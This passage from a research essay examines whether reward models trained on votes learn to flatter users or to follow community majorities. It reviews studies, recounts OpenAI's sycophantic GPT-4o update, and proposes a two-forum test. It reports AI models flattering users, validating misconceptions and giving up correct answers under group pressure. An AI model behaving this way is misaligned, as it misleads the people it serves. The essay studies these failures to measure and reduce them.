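All three models give the same result when the user and the community agree, so only cases where the two disagree can distinguish the models. But a tester who looked only at those cases would think the mixed model was neutral, because its two biases cancel out in them.

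Real replies are rarely equally good, and a reward model with a political lean may score one higher whatever the user or the community thinks. If the same two replies appear in all four cases, this advantage adds the same amount to every difference, so subtraction removes it. The average difference when the user supports a cap, minus the average when the user opposes it, equals 2u. The same calculation for the community gives 2c. This assumes that the two effects add up, which they might not. For example, a reward model could reward agreement with the user only when the community has no clear view.

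### Chat users and bystanders

Raters who reward agreement can teach a reward model either to flatter the user or to follow the majority, depending on whether the prompt reveals the raters' opinion. When chat users rate replies to their own prompts, a prompt may state the rater's opinion, so the model can learn to match it. A forum post may state the asker's opinion but not the voters', so the model can learn only what those voters usually prefer, which may be a reply that criticizes the asker.

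*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from r/AmItheAsshole. Someone who couldn't find a bin in a park left bags of rubbish on a tree branch and asked whether that was wrong. The human reply blamed the poster and said that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o cleared the poster and called the intention to clean up "commendable". A chat user might well give GPT-4o's reply a thumbs-up, but bystanders have no reason to spare the poster's feelings.

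On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

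OpenAI's checks before releasing the update mostly looked good, but none of its standard tests specifically tracked sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began to withdraw it three days later. The user trial was unlikely to expose the problem because, like the new reward signal, it relied on people judging replies to themselves.

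The case is only suggestive about thumbs ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with the ratings removed. The case also concerns only u, because the complaint was that the model agreed with each user, and ChatGPT's users have many different opinions.

### What preference data rewards

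Hired raters also seem to favour agreement with the user slightly. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then used a regression to predict the raters' choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen.

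They also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, an early chatbot. The test covered 266 common or invented misconceptions. When the user stated a misconception, a persuasive reply that agreed with the user scored higher than a brief correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the error usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. In another test, a language model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 replies to each misconception. For the hardest ones, the reply that the reward model ranked first was still sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

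These results don't separate flattery from conformity. About half of the misconceptions came from TruthfulQA and a podcast that debunks health fads, so many users and members of the public presumably share them. A reward model that gave higher scores to popular beliefs would rank the responses the same way as one that gave higher scores to the user's beliefs.

Sharma and colleagues also showed the replies to crowdworkers who had no internet access. The crowdworkers usually preferred the helpful correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Those who preferred the agreeing reply can't have done so because it flattered them, since they weren't the users who had stated the misconceptions. Some may have already believed the misconception, and others may have found the reply's argument convincing.

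The preference for agreement is stronger among some raters than others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how agreeable each reply was in three datasets. For each dataset, they took the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable reply and subtracted the percentage in which raters preferred the less agreeable one. The last column covers users' moral or interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid.

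| Dataset | Raters | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Anthropic's chatbot comparisons | Crowdworkers told to choose as if they had written the request | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Chatbot Arena's users preferred agreement most strongly where it was least appropriate. Their preference also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, whereas the crowdworkers' preference fell from 12.5 to 2.9. This is consistent with people wanting support when the reply is about their own lives. But the datasets also differ in their questions and replies, so the raters' role may not explain the difference.

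In all three datasets, raters also tended to prefer the more agreeable reply when the user had made a valid factual claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that although the raters had good reason for each of these choices, a reward model trained on many such examples could learn to reward agreement more broadly.

### Sycophancy before preference training

A chatbot can be sycophantic even if its reward model is not. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, studied three small language models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. These models learn first from ordinary text, then from example replies (supervised fine-tuning), and then from preference pairs.

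The table gives the results of two of the three tests as percentages. The opinion test measures how often a model agrees with the user's stated view on politics, philosophy or language research, and 50% is neutral. The social test, based on Cheng and colleagues' work, measures how often replies comfort the user, avoid direct advice or accept a questionable premise.

| Test and model | Ordinary text | Example replies | Preference pairs | Final version |
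|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion, SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion, OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion, Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social, SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social, OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social, Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Most of the sycophancy was present before the models saw any preference pairs. Counting the third test, which checks whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. In OLMo 3, the largest rise on the opinion test came after preference training, during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

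Human preferences may still have had an earlier influence, because larger language models that had been through preference training wrote many of the example replies. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't trace this influence and that their findings may not apply to larger models.

They also looked briefly at Reddit votes. They found a direction in each language model's activations that separates agreeing with a user from disagreeing, and measured how far texts moved the activations along it. They applied this measure to 1,000 pairs of comments from SHP, the Stanford dataset, in which the winner had at least twice the loser's Reddit score. The winning comments scored higher on this measure than the losing ones by an average of 0.006 to 0.010, depending on the model. For the pairs used to train the models, the difference was 0.020 to 0.025. The winning Reddit comment scored higher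 on the measure in only about 52% of pairs.

If the measure is sound, Reddit's voters favour agreement with the asker only slightly, and less than the raters behind ordinary preference data do. But some of the highest-scoring training data were maths problems about people such as "Mr. Johnson". Yang and colleagues noticed that high-scoring texts tended to contain names and cheerful words, so the measure may partly reflect a friendly style. SHP's r/changemyview pairs, which may reward disagreement with the asker, could also lower the difference. Because the measure concerns agreement with the asker, it does not provide an estimate of c.

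### Reward models that accept a wrong suggestion

Testing a reward model directly avoids the uncertainty about training stages. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five public reward models multiple-choice questions about mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it scored the correct answer highest. They then added a user's suggested answer to the prompt and had the model score the options again.

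| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 58% | Nearly 100% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |

An ideal reward model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second, since it had already preferred the correct answer to every question. The AllenAI model's results look most like deference, because it accepted nearly all of the correct suggestions and more than half of the wrong ones. The OpenAssistant model, which leaned left in Fulay and colleagues' audit, is harder to interpret. It rejected 40% of correct suggestions, although it had chosen those answers without help. Adding any suggestion may have disrupted its scores.

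Fein and colleagues tried to reduce reward models' agreement with users' wrong suggestions by deleting a direction in the models' activations. They couldn't do this without losing some agreement with correct suggestions or causing other problems. This may be because agreeing with a user is often right, and the models seem to represent useful and harmful agreement in much the same way.

Researchers can also test for flattery on questions that have no correct answer. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems. The user liked the poem, disliked it or gave no opinion, and UltraRM selected the best of up to 32 responses. The more responses UltraRM could choose from, the more closely the tone of the selected feedback followed the user's opinion. Subtracting a penalty for signs of sycophancy in UltraRM's activations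 reversed this trend.

Because UltraRM's training data mixed Reddit votes with other labels, the experiment doesn't show that votes caused the flattery. The design is still useful because a community is unlikely to have a settled opinion of an unfamiliar poem, so the test measures u with little interference from c. A test on political questions would instead need the community's opinion to be known in advance and varied on purpose.

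### When the community's verdict is the answer key

Personal advice often has no correct answer, so researchers have used Reddit users' verdicts as the standard. For a test called ELEPHANT, Cheng and colleagues collected 4,000 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, half with a top comment that blamed the poster and half with one that cleared the poster. Eight language models cleared an average of 42% of the posters whom the top comment had blamed, with a range from 18% to 65%. The average may be an underestimate, because the researchers counted any response that acknowledged some wrongdoing as blaming the poster.

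Later studies reuse this material. Yang and colleagues describe a version with 2,000 posts in which Reddit users blamed the poster and 1,591 pairs that describe the same conflict from both sides. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares chatbots' own interfaces with their APIs, using 1,000 posts and 1,000 pairs sampled from the same sets.

When Reddit blames a poster, the majority's verdict conflicts with the one the poster presumably wants. A model's tendency to clear the poster therefore depends on u − c, its tendency to flatter the user minus its tendency to follow the majority. It can improve its score by flattering less or by conforming more. A model that always followed the majority would blame all 2,000 posters and appear completely free of sycophancy.

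A model that judges independently could even score worse on this test than one that follows the majority. Suppose the forum's verdict was unfair in 200 of the 2,000 posts. A model that judged every case fairly would clear those 200 posters and get a sycophancy rate of 10%, while one that always agreed with the forum would get 0%. A reward model trained on r/AmItheAsshole votes might do very well by copying the majority's verdicts, and that conformity should worry its developer.

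The flaw matters less for Cheng and colleagues' purpose, which was to show that language models spare users' feelings more than people do. Most readers would probably agree with Reddit about the rubbish in the tree. Yang and colleagues' social scores also avoid most of the problem, because they measure how comforting a reply to a blamed poster was rather than its verdict. The forum's opinion affects those scores only through the choice of posts.

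The 1,591 pairs are a fairer test of flattery. Each pair consists of a post whose author Reddit users judged not to be at fault and a retelling of the same story from the other person's side. A model counts as sycophantic if it judges neither narrator to be at fault. The table illustrates this with four invented models.

| Model | Original post | Same conflict from the other side | Counts as sycophantic |
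|---|---|---|---|
| Flatterer | Clears the narrator | Clears the narrator | Yes |
| Conformist | Clears the narrator | Blames the narrator | No |
| Consistent dissenter | Blames the narrator | Clears the narrator | No |
| Harsh judge | Blames the narrator | Blames the narrator | No |

The dissenter now passes, but so does the conformist, so the pairs can measure flattery of the user (u) but not conformity to the majority (c). Counting how often a consistent model sides with Reddit wouldn't be enough to measure c either, because the model and Reddit may agree when both are right. A model that clears both narrators isn't always flattering them, though, since each may leave out facts that would count against them.

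### Majorities stated in the prompt

Other tests measure conformity by telling a language model what a group thinks. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduces one called BenchForm, built from 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. A model answers each question alone, then again after six other AI agents have all given the same wrong answer. The conformity rate is the share of its originally correct answers that become wrong.

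The largest model in each of five families had a conformity rate between 10.0% (Llama 3.1) and 39.7% (Gemma 2), averaging 23.5%. Within the Qwen2 family, the 7-billion-parameter model gave up 95.3% of its correct answers, compared with 28.9% for the 72-billion-parameter model.

In another version, the six agents answered correctly in earlier rounds before giving the wrong answer, and the average rose to 31.3%. The highest average, 47.2%, came when the agents had been wrong in earlier rounds and then gave the correct answer. Weng and colleagues call this conformity too, but rejecting a correct majority because the group was wrong before is distrust, and it shouldn't count as evidence that models follow majorities.

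Following a stated majority can also be reasonable. Six agreeing answers are some evidence about a hard question, particularly if the group has been right before. But the models had often found the correct answer alone, and the six agents gave them no better argument for changing it.

A similar method, often called a bandwagon test, works for AI judges, which are language models that choose between two responses. The tester adds a sentence such as "Most readers preferred the second response" and checks whether the judge changes its choice. Reversing the sentence to favour the first response shows whether the judge follows the majority or only reacts to the extra text. The same test works for reward models, because the sentence can go in the prompt.

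Vote-trained reward models are harder to test because nobody states the majority's opinion. Any opinion the model learned from votes is in its weights, so the tester has no sentence to delete or reverse. The model may score arguments for rent caps higher, as it does clear writing, without representing that opinion as the majority's. If the tester swaps the supporting reply for the opposing one, the content changes too, so the new score could reflect a better argument, a more familiar style or a political lean from pretraining.

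A reward model could also pass every test with a stated majority and still have a strong learned bias. Its scores might stay the same when the prompt claims that most people support a rent cap, because thousands of earlier votes had already trained it to reward support for one. A model with no learned bias about rents might still give higher scores to answers that match whatever majority the prompt describes.

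### A test that varies both

None of these studies varies the user's opinion and the community's opinion independently. Researchers could do so by training two reward models from the same language model, one on votes from a tenants' forum and one on votes from a landlords' forum. The forums should be similar in size, topics and writing style. Posts can reveal only some of a community's opinions, so the researchers would also survey members about rent caps and other issues, much as Zhao and colleagues surveyed political subreddits.

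Next, they would write pairs of replies that take opposite sides, and people outside both forums would rate each reply's accuracy, clarity and tone. They would test each pair with three prompts, in which the user supports the policy, opposes it or gives no opinion, as in Papadatos and Freedman's test with poems. Both reward models would score the same texts.

An invented result shows what the weights would be. The table gives the score of the reply supporting a rent cap minus the score of the reply opposing it.

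| Votes used for training | User supports a cap | User opposes a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants' forum | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Landlords' forum | −0.2 | −0.6 |

Changing the user's opinion from opposing to supporting a cap raises the difference by 0.4 in both rows, so u is 0.2. Changing the forum from landlords to tenants raises it by 1.0 in both columns, so c is 0.5. The average of all four numbers, +0.1, is the supporting reply's advantage regardless of what the user or the forum thinks. This advantage could come from better writing or from a lean in the original language model. In this example, the forum's opinion has a larger effect than the user's, but a standard sycophancy test would detect only the user's influence.

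A model trained on votes from a forum like r/changemyview could even have a negative u. It would look exceptionally resistant to flattery while still preferring the forum's opinion. KARMA's sycophancy scores would not reveal that preference because they concern only the user's belief.

The user's opinion must not reveal which community the user belongs to, because a tester could then mistake a learned community preference for flattery. Some prompts should therefore come from tenants who oppose a rent cap and landlords who support one.

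The neutral prompt also needs the same background about the user, so that the prompts differ only in the opinion. In tests of 14 language models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that adding a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Adding a conversation with a different person also raised it, while adding a long analytical text slightly lowered it. Personal context can therefore increase agreement even when it comes from someone other than the user.

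A third reward model, trained on the same posts with the winners chosen at random, would show how much of the preference came from the language model or from training itself. To compare the models, the researchers would divide each difference by the spread of that model's scores. They would need to repeat the training several times and use many issues, including some where tenants and landlords agree and some unrelated to politics. Otherwise, they could mistake a chance difference between two training runs for the influence of a community.

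Researchers could run part of this test on the forum-only version of WorldPM without training anything. They would choose issues on which Stack Exchange users have a known majority view and vary the opinion stated in the prompt. This would measure u and show whether the scores tend to follow the majority across issues. It couldn't show whether the pattern came from the votes or from the underlying language model.
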